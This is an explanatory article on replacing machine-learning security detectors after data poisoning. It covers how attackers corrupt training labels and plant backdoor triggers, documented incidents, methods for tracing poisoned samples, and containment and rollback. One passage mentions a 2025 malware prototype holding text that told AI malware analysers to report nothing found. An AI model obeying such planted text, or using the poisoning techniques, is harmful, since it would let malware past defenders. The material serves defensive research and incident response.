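# Replacing security detectors after a data-poisoning attack

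## Security detectors, their updates and data poisoning

A security detector is a trained model that labels a file, message or event as malicious or harmless. Antivirus products, spam filters and intrusion-detection systems contain such models. Detectors usually run alongside detection rules, which are hand-written or generated patterns that flag matching activity. A team can change these rules, many of which antivirus companies call signatures, without retraining a model. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to make the model trained on it misbehave. Because a detector learns from this data, an attacker who corrupts it can change what the detector flags and what it lets through. The samples that the attacker inserted or altered form the poison set. A security team that confirms such an attack has to replace the corrupted detector with a sound one on every system that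 ran it, while ordinary attacks keep arriving.

### Training, thresholds and updates

Training starts with files whose labels the team trusts. Software converts each file into features. In Drebin, a widely used method for Android apps, these are mostly yes-or-no facts, such as whether the app requests a certain permission, calls a certain system function or contains a certain network address. In *Trust Under Siege* (2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues extracted 732,800 such features from about 40,000 apps. A learning algorithm then determines how much each feature should count, and the finished model gives any new app a score.

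A detector gives each item a score and labels it malicious if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also produces more false positives, which are harmless items labelled malicious. Raising it produces more false negatives, which are malicious items labelled harmless. A common way to choose the threshold is to fix the false-positive rate that customers will tolerate and accept the resulting detection rate. In a small experiment on 1,000 apps, Lan and colleagues trained a neural network that caught 66.8% of malware when the threshold allowed one false positive per thousand harmless apps, and 78.3% when it allowed one per hundred. Commercial products need a far lower false-positive rate than either. In *Protecting the Protector*, a talk on Microsoft's defences, Parikh (2018) gave the example of a model for which scores above 0.90 meant a false-positive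 rate of 0.0001%, or one harmless file in a million.

The vendor or security team then ships the detector to its fleet, meaning all the machines and services that run it. Parikh described models in two places, on the customer's machine and in the vendor's cloud. A model on the machine works without a connection, but an attacker can repeatedly test files against a private copy without anyone noticing. A cloud model prevents this private testing. A team can also replace a cloud model centrally, whereas it has to send a new on-machine model to every machine.

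Malware detectors become outdated quickly as new malware appears. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) cites about 450,000 new malware samples a day at the testing institute AV-TEST and more than a million files a day at VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus engines and shares the results. Retraining on everything ever collected is impractical at that volume, and retraining only on the newest files makes a model forget older malware. Vendors can update models incrementally instead, but in the paper's experiments, which involved no poisoning, models missed up to 3–6% of the malware samples they had caught before an update. Missing old malware after an update is therefore not enough on its own to show that someone tampered with the data.

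People cannot label 450,000 samples a day by hand. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes how Microsoft's antivirus operation handled the volume. Automated systems collected samples from customers and other companies, ran and dissected them, and rescanned them with other vendors' products. They combined the results with each file's reputation data, assigned a label and a malware family, generated a detection rule, and sent it through a release pipeline. They then used reports from customers' machines, partly to catch false positives. The design is more than a decade old and mostly concerns generated rules, but a trained detector needs the same inputs.

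### Where outsiders can reach the data

Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, and security companies get samples from it and from each other. Batchelder and Jia reported that two files crafted by an attacker appeared in AV-TEST's test set in August 2013, because vendors give samples to aggregators, aggregators pass them to testers, and testers ultimately trust the vendors.

Detection labels can also spread from one vendor to another. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab described an experiment in *On the way to better testing* (2010), on its research blog Securelist. Staff created 20 clean files, added a fake detection for ten of them to Kaspersky's own product, and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies' products were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky conceded that aggressive heuristics probably explained some of this, and its rival ESET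 pointed out in *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors had detected only one or two of the files. Boris Sharov, chief executive of another Russian antivirus company, Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test. Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing lab and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and within a week about half of all the products did, although Dr.Web had never labelled them malicious. Both companies had a commercial interest in embarrassing imitators, so their figures are a poor guide to how common copying was, but it is hard to doubt that copying happened. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, a Kaspersky analyst and an ESET researcher jointly called the spread of false positives between vendors a major issue.

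Researchers who build detectors routinely copy their labels from antivirus scanners. In two of the Android datasets that Ghiani and colleagues used, an app is labelled harmless if no VirusTotal scanner flags it, and malicious if at least ten do in one dataset or at least four in the other. Lan and colleagues showed how to exploit this by adding to harmless apps one tiny file that antivirus engines recognise as malware, in one case a 55-byte image. They placed the file in a folder that common feature extractors ignore, so the training data contains the features of a harmless app with the label "malicious". Engines flagged all 160 apps that the researchers uploaded, with an average of 13 of 62 engines flagging each app, which is enough to pass either dataset's cut-off. As a control, the researchers uploaded 20,284 apps that they had repackaged without the extra file, and no engine flagged any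 of them.

Mail users also supply labels when they mark a message as spam or not spam. The remaining channel is telemetry, the data that installed products send back to the vendor. Batchelder and Jia warned that fake telemetry could build a false reputation for a file. The attacker had used Tor, a network that hides the sender's location, for uploads, but they found nothing suspicious in the reports that arrived through it. Five years later Parikh wrote that Microsoft had to contend with synthetic traffic that attackers had designed to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate.

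### What the security team sees

Researchers usually classify poisoning by method and target. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes indiscriminate attacks, which raise a model's errors overall, from targeted attacks on chosen samples and from backdoor attacks, which rely on a planted pattern. During an incident, it is more useful for a team to ask whether the detector misses attacks in general, misses them only when a certain feature is present, or flags harmless files.

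Poisoning that makes a detector miss malware in general looks like ageing, because the detection rate also drifts down as malware changes. The team will naturally retrain on fresh data, which may contain more poison. The attacker can cause these misses by getting malicious samples labelled harmless or, as Lan and colleagues did, by getting harmless apps labelled malicious. The mislabelled apps push up the scores of other harmless apps. If the team holds its false-positive rate fixed, it has to raise the threshold, and malware that used to score just above the old threshold now gets through. In Lan and colleagues' larger experiment, with about 32,000 training samples, 328 spoofed apps were enough to cut the neural network's detection rate by 10% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

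If the team holds the detection rate fixed instead, the same poison set causes more false alarms, and how many more depends a good deal on the type of model. With 1,643 spoofed apps in the training data and detection held at 95%, the neural network's false-positive rate rose from 2.1% to 6.9%, while the rate for a model built from many small decision trees rose only from 0.6% to 1.0%. Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning in a laboratory and did not try to corrupt any vendor's product.

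Misses that occur only when a trigger is present are much harder to notice. A trigger is a feature that the attacker adds to an input so that a poisoned model gives the wrong label. The attacker plants training samples that contain the trigger and are labelled "harmless". The model learns to associate the two, so malware with the trigger passes. Ordinary test files do not contain the trigger, so routine measurements look normal. The team would need to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's inputs that the model labels as the attacker wants, but it cannot do this without knowing or guessing the trigger. The first visible sign is more likely to be a break-in that the detector should have caught, perhaps followed by another in which the missed file has the same odd feature.

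False positives usually get noticed, because many products use automated response, meaning they act on a verdict without prior human approval, for example by quarantining a file. Customers complain when a program stops working, though at first this looks like a faulty update rather than an attack. An attacker who targets a single program can attract much less notice. Lan and colleagues made altered clones of one harmless app and got them labelled malicious, so that the original resembled training examples labelled malicious. In some configurations, five clones were enough to make the trained detector flag the untouched original, and poisoning 0.015% of the training data left the detector's overall performance intact. Only the app's developer and users would have reason to suspect anything.

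### Documented cases

Gmail's spam filter is the clearest case of attackers trying to make a detector miss threats in general. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein called them attempts and gave no figure for extra spam that reached inboxes, so the post shows that the attack is real and repeated, but not how well it works. To prevent such attacks, the post suggests limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and refusing to launch one that fails on a curated set of known attacks and known good mail.

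The VirusTotal poisoning case is less well documented. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates it to 2020 and lists the attacker as unknown. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time, all with the same compile time and with 74 to 98% similar code. The uploader had turned one original file into many mutants with metame, a program that rewrites code automatically. Some of the mutants would not run. According to Adversarial Threat Matrix's *added VirusTotal case-study*, an earlier text of the case, several vendors nevertheless began to classify them as the ransomware, which poisoned the data that models use to recognise the family. The case is decent evidence that someone polluted a shared feed, but it only weakly supports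 the claim that a working detector got worse, because the ATLAS entry has no references and no measurement of any detector before and after the attack.

Microsoft documented harm from a data-poisoning attack in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013). On 6 March 2013, someone fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of detection patterns from the company and other vendors. The systems misclassified the files as disguised malware and generated a rule that also matched legitimate code. The next day, they issued three incorrect detections, covering a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected the detections and released fixes within eight hours. From late April, the same attacker or another one sent about 2,000 junk files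 that seemed designed to probe weaknesses in the rules.

This incident came back into the news in August 2015, when Reuters published allegations by two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab. They said the company had secretly worked for more than ten years, most intensively from 2009 to 2013, to make the products of rivals including Microsoft, AVG and Avast flag harmless files. In one technique, they said, engineers inserted bad code into common software and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rivals' products would flag the altered file and then the clean original. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said it had run only the public 2010 experiment and had itself suffered false positives in 2012 after an unknown party uploaded bad files. Sharov, a competitor with little reason to defend Kaspersky, also questioned the story. Reuters said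 it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident.

Microsoft, Avast, AVG and Kaspersky all described receiving doctored files, so the evidence of an attack does not depend on the two anonymous sources. Who carried it out remains unresolved. Batchelder told Reuters that the culprit did not really matter, because the whole industry's systems relied on trust and needed fixing either way. This seems right for a team that has to repair a detector, at least in the first days.

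Newer confirmed cases are scarce. Twenty-five case studies that MITRE added between December 2025 and July 2026 include no poisoned security detector. The closest is a malware prototype from June 2025 containing text that instructed AI-based malware analysers to report that they had found nothing. It did not work on the models that the security company Check Point tried, and it targeted a model during scanning rather than its training data. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that poisoning has stopped, because a vendor has little to gain from announcing that someone corrupted its product. None of the cases above involves a trigger either, but triggers are the hardest kind of poison to notice, so that would probably be true whether or not attackers use them.

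It also seems that no organisation has published a full account of how it replaced a trained detector after confirmed poisoning. The closest is Microsoft's 2013 talk, in which Batchelder and Jia listed the changes that followed: automatic recognition of crafted clean files, a stricter type of rule that requires an exact cryptographic match, monitoring for anomalies in telemetry, and a request that companies vouch for where their shared samples come from. But Microsoft was repairing generated rules, which a team can withdraw individually. Poisoned data affects parameters throughout a trained model, so deleting any one part does not remove its influence. Guidance on the full response therefore has to draw on laboratory research on poisoning and its removal, the record of security updates that failed for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and general guidance on incident response. Each covers only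 some of the steps, and the laboratory work mostly uses datasets far smaller than a vendor's.

The response pieced together from these sources starts with tracing. The team works out which samples the attacker planted and which model versions learned from them, so that it can identify the last version trained before any poisoned data entered. Meanwhile, it protects the fleet with whatever it can deploy quickly, such as that clean version or new detection rules. It then rebuilds the detector, either by retraining on cleaned data or by unlearning, which changes the trained model so that it behaves as if the chosen samples had never been in its training data. Before release, the team tests whether the poison's effect has gone and whether the new detector flags harmless files. It then sends the detector to a small group of systems before the rest. Throughout, people need to supervise the automated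 responses that act on the detector's verdicts. Finally, the team reviews the poisoned detector's verdicts, restores anything the detector wrongly quarantined, looks for attacks it missed, and reports the incident to those affected.

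## Tracing the poisoned data and the affected model versions

Tracing usually starts from one wrong verdict, such as malware that the detector labelled harmless and investigators found after a break-in. The team has to work back from that file to the training samples that caused the mistake, then forward to every model version that learned from them and every machine that ran those versions. Researchers have tested several methods for finding the samples. Finding the versions and machines depends on the team's own records, and hardly anyone has studied it.

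### Poisoning, evasion or ordinary error

Most wrong verdicts have nothing to do with poisoning. Every detector makes mistakes, and attackers also use evasion, which means altering a malicious file until an unpoisoned model mislabels it. In both cases there is no poisoned training data to find. An easy check is to run the file through older versions of the detector. If a version from well before the suspected attack also mislabels it, poisoning is less likely. If the older version labels it correctly, that is only weak evidence of poisoning, because Ghiani and colleagues found that ordinary updates also make detectors miss malware they used to catch.

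A better test checks how the mistake depends on the training data. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) divides the training samples into two groups and makes the model forget each group in turn. Evasion and ordinary errors depend on fine details of the model, so forgetting either group should disturb the wrong verdict. A planted error depends on the poison, so the model can forget a large group of clean samples and still make the same mistake, often with higher confidence. If forgetting each group disturbs the verdict, the tool rules out poisoning as the cause and stops.

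Shan and colleagues tested the tool on 2,000 evasive inputs and 500 ordinary mistakes from five datasets, including one of malware, and it never identified poisoning as the cause. That is a good laboratory result, but nobody had designed those inputs to mislead the tool. They warn that an attacker could craft an input that makes the tool trace the error to an innocent data supplier, and they want a person to confirm the finding before anyone takes lasting action.

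### Why scoring samples one by one fails

An obvious way to find the poisoned data is to score each training sample by how much it contributed to the wrong verdict. Influence functions, the best-known technique for this, estimate without retraining the model how its output would change if one sample had been missing. Shan and colleagues tried them on an image classifier with a simple planted trigger. Both precision (the share of flagged samples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned samples that were flagged) were below 69%. On a dataset of 1.28 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

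Influence functions can miss poisoned samples partly because many samples produce the same effect. When thousands of them train a model to make the same error, removing one changes almost nothing. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found another cause. A model often learns planted samples quickly and becomes very confident about them. Influence functions rely on gradients, which describe how a sample would change the model's parameters. A sample that the model already predicts confidently has a tiny gradient, so the method ranks it as unimportant. Hammoudeh and Lowd rescaled all gradients to the same length, leaving only their direction to affect the ranking. In a deliberately easy test with 150 planted images among 10,000 clean ones, this improved the ranking of the planted images by up to 25 times on a standard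 measure.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, published in 2026, reports a similar test with a trigger in 1% of the training images, in which uncorrected influence-based methods again struggled to retrieve the planted samples.

### How Poison Forensics finds the group

Poison Forensics looks for innocent groups of training samples that it can rule out, rather than scoring samples individually. It needs the exact input that the model got wrong, the wrong label, the model, the training procedure and the complete training data. The team does not have to know the kind of attack, but the method assumes that the attacker controlled at most half of the training data and had no access to the finished model's parameters.

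It begins by working out how each training sample affected the model. For every sample, it calculates how the parameters in the model's last layer would have to change for the detector to rate that sample 50% malicious and 50% harmless. Samples that affected the model in similar ways produce similar changes. A standard clustering algorithm then uses these changes to sort all the samples into two clusters. Two files that look unrelated to an analyst can end up together if they had the same effect on the model.

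Next comes the unlearning test. The program takes a copy of the model and trains it a little further, so that it has no opinion about one cluster but still gives the original labels for everything else. It then runs the misclassified input through this copy and measures the loss, a number that is small when the model is confident in a given label and large when it is not. If *x* is the input, *y* the wrong label, *F* the original model and *F⁻* the copy, the program clears the cluster as innocent when

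loss(*F⁻*(*x*), *y*) ≤ loss(*F*(*x*), *y*)

When the model forgets an innocent cluster, its confidence in the wrong answer stays the same or rises. This makes sense because removing innocent data leaves a higher proportion of poison in what remains. In one image experiment, the original loss was 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model forgot an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 when it forgot a poisoned one.

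The program sets the cleared cluster aside, splits the remaining samples into two new clusters and tests again. When it can't split or clear any more samples, it reports the rest as the poison set. Tracing simple image triggers took three or four rounds on average, while tracing a subtler attack that left all labels correct took 10.7.

### Results and limits

Shan and colleagues tested the method on eight image tasks and one malware task, using 1,000 wrong verdicts in each. The method's headline figures of 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall are the lowest across the nine tasks, and both come from an attack on an image classifier.

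The malware task is more relevant here. It used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 training samples of Windows programs, each described by 2,351 features. The trigger was a pattern in 128 features that a model uses to recognise harmless software. The attacker poisoned 1% of the data, or about 6,000 samples, without changing any labels, so checking the labels would not have revealed the attack. Poison Forensics reached 99.2% precision and 98.2% recall in about an hour on one machine. The researchers also adapted two older defences to the same job. A search for statistical outliers reached 2.1% precision and 15.1% recall, and a program for reconstructing the trigger found nothing.

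Small error rates still matter when the poison set is large. Suppose an attacker planted 10,000 samples. At 96.8% recall, the team finds 9,680 and leaves 320 in the data. At 98.4% precision, it flags about 9,837 samples in total, so it also discards about 157 clean ones. With the malware figures, it would leave 180 poisoned samples and discard about 79 clean ones.

Losing 157 innocent samples hardly matters to a vendor that has millions. The 320 missed poisoned samples are a bigger concern, because an incomplete poison set can undermine some repair methods. They may be less potent than average, though. In an attack that used photographs of people wearing a particular pair of glasses, removing the samples that tracing had missed lowered the attack success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of random poisoned samples.

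The method has limits that matter more than these error rates:

- It cannot start without an observed attack input. A team that suspects its data but has not caught a planted error has nothing to trace.
- It finds only the poison behind that one event. If someone else planted a different trigger, or the same attacker planted two for separate uses, the other poison stays in the data.
- It is a poor fit for poisoning that makes a detector miss malware in general, because no single miss points clearly to the poison.
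- It needs a neural network, since the clustering uses gradients. Many malware detectors consist of decision trees, which have no gradients of this kind.

Shan and colleagues also simulated attackers who tried to hide from the tool by disguising their poison or surrounding it with decoys. The tool's precision and recall stayed above 90%, and strong disguises tended to ruin the attack. But most of these tests did not include the malware task.

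### What later work found

Later experiments produced weaker results than the 2022 ones above. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, ran Poison Forensics on about 20,400 images in which some categories were much more common than others. They planted a trigger in 10% of the images and mislabeled those images as a common category. Poison Forensics caught all of the roughly 2,000 poisoned images but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones, or roughly 3,500 images, so its precision was about 37%.

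This is a serious weakness for security teams because harmless files often outnumber malicious ones in training data, and an attacker who wants malware to get through will usually plant samples labelled harmless. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a malware detector, so the size of the problem there is unknown. A team with unbalanced data should probably treat the output as a list of suspect samples.

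The team can then extend or correct that list with samples that analysts have checked themselves. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares every training sample with a small set of examples that experts have confirmed as poisoned or clean, and flags those that more closely resemble the poisoned ones. Against three image attacks without triggers, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. In a set of 50,000 images, about half of the discarded images could still have been clean, but a team can usually spare them.

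Han and colleagues tested only images, and the confirmed examples are hard to get. They cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the correctly labeled poisoned images. Malware analysts may not do much better. They can run a program to establish that it is harmless, but a poisoned sample may be a harmless program whose trigger is hidden in features that do not affect its behavior.

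Other researchers now apply tracing to language models, which matters if a detector is built on one. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 training examples and traced the resulting behaviour back to the poisoned ones. Standard gradient-based methods did badly, while a method that uses the model's internal representations had nearly 100% precision. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a tool that traces malicious code suggestions to the training examples responsible for them.

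### Data lineage and the last clean version

Once the team has a list of poisoned samples, it still needs data lineage to identify which detectors to replace. Data lineage means records that link each data source to the datasets, model versions and machines it affected. Shan and colleagues describe the provenance of training data as an open problem, and there seems to be no published test of how well lineage records work after a detector has been poisoned. The case for keeping these records therefore rests on reasoning about how teams build and ship detectors.

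| Record for each | What to write down | What the team can look up later |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample | A fingerprint of the file, its source and arrival time, and every label with its date and origin | What else came from the same source |
| Training dataset | The exact samples and labels it contained | Which datasets include poison |
| Model version | Its dataset, its training settings and any earlier version it was built on | Which versions learned from poison |
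| Machine | When it started and stopped using each version | When its verdicts were unreliable |

A team can easily neglect to record where samples came from when most arrive automatically, often from the external or crowdsourced threat feeds that *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) identifies as entry points for poisoned data. If the team records only "VirusTotal" for a million files, it cannot separate one uploader's files from everyone else's. It should keep any information the feed provides about the original uploader, and store the records where someone who breaks into the training system cannot edit them.

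With these records, the team can identify the last clean version. Suppose an attacker begins uploading poisoned files on 3 March. The team froze the dataset for version 41 on 1 March and the dataset for version 42 on 8 March, and the version 42 dataset includes some of the poisoned files. Version 41 is the last clean version, even if its training run did not finish until 5 March, because the team froze its dataset before the attack began.

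The period of exposure can differ between machines. If the team released version 42 on 12 March, a server that updated at once has been exposed since that day, while a laptop that stayed switched off until 2 April has been exposed only since then. The period ends when the machine stops using version 42 and everything built on it. The team will later have to recheck the verdicts from that period.

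Real cases will be messier, partly because tracing misses some poisoned samples and flags some innocent ones. To estimate when the attack began, it makes more sense to look for a source and a period in which flagged samples are concentrated, and to have analysts check the oldest ones by hand, than to rely on the date of the oldest flagged sample. If the 157 innocent samples in the earlier example were spread evenly over three years of data, the oldest would on average date from the first week. A team that took that date as the start of the attack would reject almost every version it had.

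Tracing may miss some poisoned samples that arrived before the oldest one found, so a version that predates that sample may still be poisoned. A cautious team would go back to the suspicious source's first contribution, or to the earliest date on which the attacker could have had access. It can also run the known attack inputs through older versions and treat any that make the same mistake as suspect. A version that classifies the inputs correctly isn't necessarily clean, because it may have been trained on too few poisoned samples to change its output, or contain a different trigger. But going too far back makes the detector worse at recognizing recent malware.

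The team needs the date of every label change as well as each file's arrival date, because an attacker may corrupt the label of a file that has been in the collection for years. When a vendor updates a detector incrementally, a new version that started from a poisoned one is affected even if all the new training files were clean. Any model whose training labels came from the poisoned detector's verdicts is also affected.

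### Detectors trained by several organisations

In federated learning, several organisations train one shared model without handing over their data, so no single team holds all of it. A central server sends out the current model, each organisation trains it on its own data and returns the changes, and the server combines them and repeats the process. Poison Forensics needs the complete training data, so the server cannot run it directly. Investigators instead try to identify which organisation supplied the poison.

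Jia and colleagues built FLForensics for this. During training, the server saves the shared model and every organisation's changes at regular intervals, by default every ten rounds. When a wrong verdict turns up, the server gives each organisation a score:

*s* = −Σ *α*ₜ ∇loss(*x*, *y*; *w*ₜ) · *g*ₜ

Here *w*ₜ is the shared model in saved round *t*, *g*ₜ is the change the organisation sent back, and *α*ₜ is the learning rate, which controls how far the model moves each round. The score adds up how far the organisation's changes pushed the model towards the wrong label *y* for the input *x*.

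An honest organisation can also score high if nearly all its files are harmless, because it will push the model towards "harmless" for almost any input. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score using an unrelated input, which can be random noise. The honest organisation scores high on both inputs, while a malicious one scores high mainly on the attack input. FLForensics then clusters the organisations by their two scores and flags those whose second score is low relative to the first.

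The researchers simulated 40 to 100 participants, a fifth of them malicious, using four image datasets and one of tweets. FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of participants correctly in all 15 combinations of dataset and attack. Without the second score, it wrongly flagged at least a tenth of the honest participants in 13 of the 15. The saved records took up 3 to 22 gigabytes and would grow with model size and the number of participants. Jia and colleagues also adapted the method to tell planted errors from other mistakes, and it correctly identified 48 of 50 planted errors and 49 of 50 others. They did not test the method on a security detector, and it fails when the poisoning causes errors in general.

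Some evidence from malware supports a related method. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) studied joint training in which encryption-like techniques keep each organisation's data secret even from the servers that do the training. An earlier approach removed the influence of each organisation's data from the model in turn and checked whether the wrong verdict went away. This works badly when several organisations hold poisoned data, because removing the influence of one leaves that of the others, so each looks innocent. In a test with EMBER, the earlier approach identified 5.9% of the malicious organisations, compared with 98.4% for UTrace.

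UTrace compares the gradient of the wrong verdict with the gradients of the training samples, and scores each organisation by its few most suspicious samples, so a large amount of clean data does not hide a small amount of poison. Poison Forensics should be less vulnerable than UTrace to poison spread across several organisations, because it groups samples by their effect and ignores who owns them. But Rose and colleagues argue that attackers could exploit its approximate method of forgetting data.

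UTrace did much worse on two image attacks that leave labels correct. When four of the ten organisations were malicious and false accusations were strictly limited, it flagged almost none of the malicious ones. For one of the attacks, it still ranked a malicious organisation first every time, so investigators can use the ranking to decide where to look even when it cannot support an accusation.

Data owners may have to delete their files after training, for example under privacy law. UTrace saves compressed gradients and copies of the model from different points in training, so the servers can still trace an attack after the original data is deleted. The organisation they identify may itself be a victim, if an attacker broke into its systems or fed it bad samples. It then has to search its own lineage records for the source.

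## Protecting systems before a replacement is ready

An attacker can keep using a planted trigger while the security team traces the poison and rebuilds the detector. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that understanding why an AI system failed can take weeks, and says every system should have a short-term containment plan before deployment. For a poisoned detector, the plan should start with copying the model, data and logs as evidence. The team then stops automatic retraining, cuts off the suspect data source, and chooses interim protection to limit harm until a replacement is ready.

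### Copying the evidence

Copying the model, training data and logs comes first because later steps can destroy evidence that investigators need. An incremental update may overwrite the model's parameters, cleaning a dataset removes the poison, and many systems delete old logs automatically. A team that has lost part of its training data, for example, cannot run the tracing tool Poison Forensics.

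The copies should include:

- the poisoned model and every stored earlier version, with their thresholds and training settings
- the dataset behind each version, with the history of every label
- the software that extracts features from files, since an attacker may have exploited something it ignores
- the misclassified files and the scores that the detector gave them
- logs of uploads, label changes, releases and access to the training system

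The team should also record a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy and store it where the attacker cannot reach it, so that anyone can later check that the copy is unchanged. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, usually called SP 800-61r3, is the general incident-response guide of the US standards agency NIST. In it, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) count such data as evidence even when nobody expects a prosecution, though they accept that many teams will not keep a formal chain of custody, meaning a record of everyone who has handled the evidence. They recommend weighing the chance of a prosecution and the cost of storage when deciding what to keep. A vendor with too much training data to copy in an afternoon can immediately suspend all deletion and copy the data later.

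Published advice differs on whether evidence or containment comes first. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends making forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's weights. Microsoft's 2026 guidance on AI incidents recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. This conflict is mostly avoidable for a detector, because copying one model and a few misclassified files is quick, and none of the interim protections below requires the team to alter the stored model or its training data. If the detector is quarantining software that a hospital needs, the team should release that software immediately and record what it changed. It should not retrain or clean anything until it has made the copies.

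### Stopping retraining and cutting off the source

If a detector retrains on a schedule, the next run may learn from more poisoned data or build on the poisoned version. The team should pause these runs and block any version waiting for release. It should also pause retraining of other models that learn from the detector's verdicts, and pause any rule generator that uses the same feed. In the 2013 attack on Microsoft, the harm to customers came from automatically generated rules.

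While retraining is paused, the detector falls further behind new malware every day. Analysts can partly make up for this by writing detection rules for new malware families, but the pause still needs an end date. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure should last. Their examples are an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary one removed within two weeks, and a permanent solution. A retraining pause probably belongs with the two-week measures, and someone should have to justify extending it.

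If the team's records identify the uploader, it can block that uploader alone. Otherwise it may have to suspend the whole feed and lose much of its supply of fresh malware. If the attacker broke into the labelling system, the team has to close the stolen account and find out how the attacker got in, because blocking a feed will not help. Nelson and colleagues also recommend looking for signs of the attack on other potential targets, because a superficial search can let an incident continue unnoticed. For a detector, those targets include every feed that carries the same files, since security companies share samples.

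The team can keep accepting the attacker's uploads and store them where no training run will read them. This provides more evidence, and the attacker may take longer to notice that the attack has been discovered. Nelson and colleagues describe a similar tactic, in which defenders redirect an intruder to an isolated system and watch. They warn that delaying containment this way can be dangerous and advise consulting lawyers first. Storing poisoned data without training on it is less risky, but the trigger already in the model still works, so the team needs interim protection whether or not it accepts the uploads.

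### Choosing interim protection

There seems to be no published comparison of interim protections after a poisoning attack. The comparison below is based on reasoning about how detectors work, and its speeds are rough estimates that assume the necessary systems already exist.

| Option | Speed | Most useful against | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a verdict in the cloud | Minutes | Specific files the team has found | Altered copies still get through |
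| Adding a rule for the trigger | Hours, plus delivery | A known trigger | Harmless files may contain the trigger |
| Moving the threshold | Minutes in the cloud, longer on machines | Errors spread over many files | Fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other |
| Adding a second detector | Hours if one is ready | An unknown trigger | More false positives and slower scans |
| Rollback | Hours, plus delivery | An unknown trigger or widespread errors | More missed recent malware |

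Some products send a file's fingerprint to the vendor's server for a verdict before the file runs. The team can change that verdict without updating the fleet. This is also the quickest way to release a harmless program that the detector wrongly flags. But changing a single byte gives a file a new fingerprint, and a machine without a connection gets no verdict. Microsoft calls lists of allowed and blocked items necessary in an emergency but "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because attackers adapt.

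A rule that detects the trigger can cover files that the team has never seen. Analysts write one by looking for features that the missed file shares with the traced poison set. However, an attacker can build a trigger from features that are common in harmless software. The trigger in Shan and colleagues' malware experiment had 128 features. A rule that required only a few of them could flag a lot of legitimate software, while a rule that required all of them might miss a malicious file that had most but not all of them.

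When the rule matches, the team can reduce this problem by ignoring the poisoned model's "harmless" verdict and sending the file to another detector or an analyst without quarantining it. Harmless files with the trigger then cause delay and extra work, but customers' programs keep running.

Lowering the detection threshold is a poor defence against a trigger. A poisoned model can be very confident that a triggered file is harmless, so the team might have to lower the threshold a long way to catch it, and the detector would produce large numbers of false positives well before that point.

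A new threshold makes more sense when the poisoning has shifted scores across many files. It still cannot restore the old accuracy, because the scores of harmless and malicious files now overlap more, so the team can only choose between more false alarms and more missed malware. One compromise is to raise the threshold for automatic quarantine and keep a lower one for alerts.

The team can run a second detector alongside the poisoned one and flag a file if either model does. An attack then gets through only if both models miss it. This also increases false positives. If each detector flags one harmless file in a thousand, the pair may flag up to two in a thousand. When the poison makes the detector flag harmless files, the team should instead flag a file only if both detectors do, although this will miss more attacks. In either case, the second detector needs different training data, because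 a model trained on the same feed may have learned the same trigger.

### When rollback is worth it

Rolling back to the last clean version of the detector removes the effect of every trigger planted since then, including ones the team does not know about. But that version was not trained on recent malware.

Suppose a fleet receives 10,000 malicious files a day, and 100 of them carry the trigger. The poisoned model misses 5% of the 9,900 files without the trigger and 95% of the 100 with it. The last clean version is out of date and misses 12% of all 10,000.

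| Detector | Ordinary malware missed | Triggered files missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 495 | 95 | 590 |
| Last clean version | 1,188 | 12 | 1,200 |

Rollback doubles the total, which makes it look like a mistake. But the misses are not equally harmful. Rollback prevents 83 triggered misses and adds 693 ordinary ones. If a triggered miss costs *c* times as much as an ordinary miss, rollback is better when

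83*c* > 693, or *c* > 8.3

It's plausible that *c* is higher than this. Someone who went to the trouble of poisoning a detector probably has valuable targets, while much ordinary malware is indiscriminate and other defences may stop it. This is a guess until investigators know what the triggered files do. The decision to roll back can also differ between machines. A company might roll back the servers that hold customer records and leave its laptops on the newer version with extra rules.

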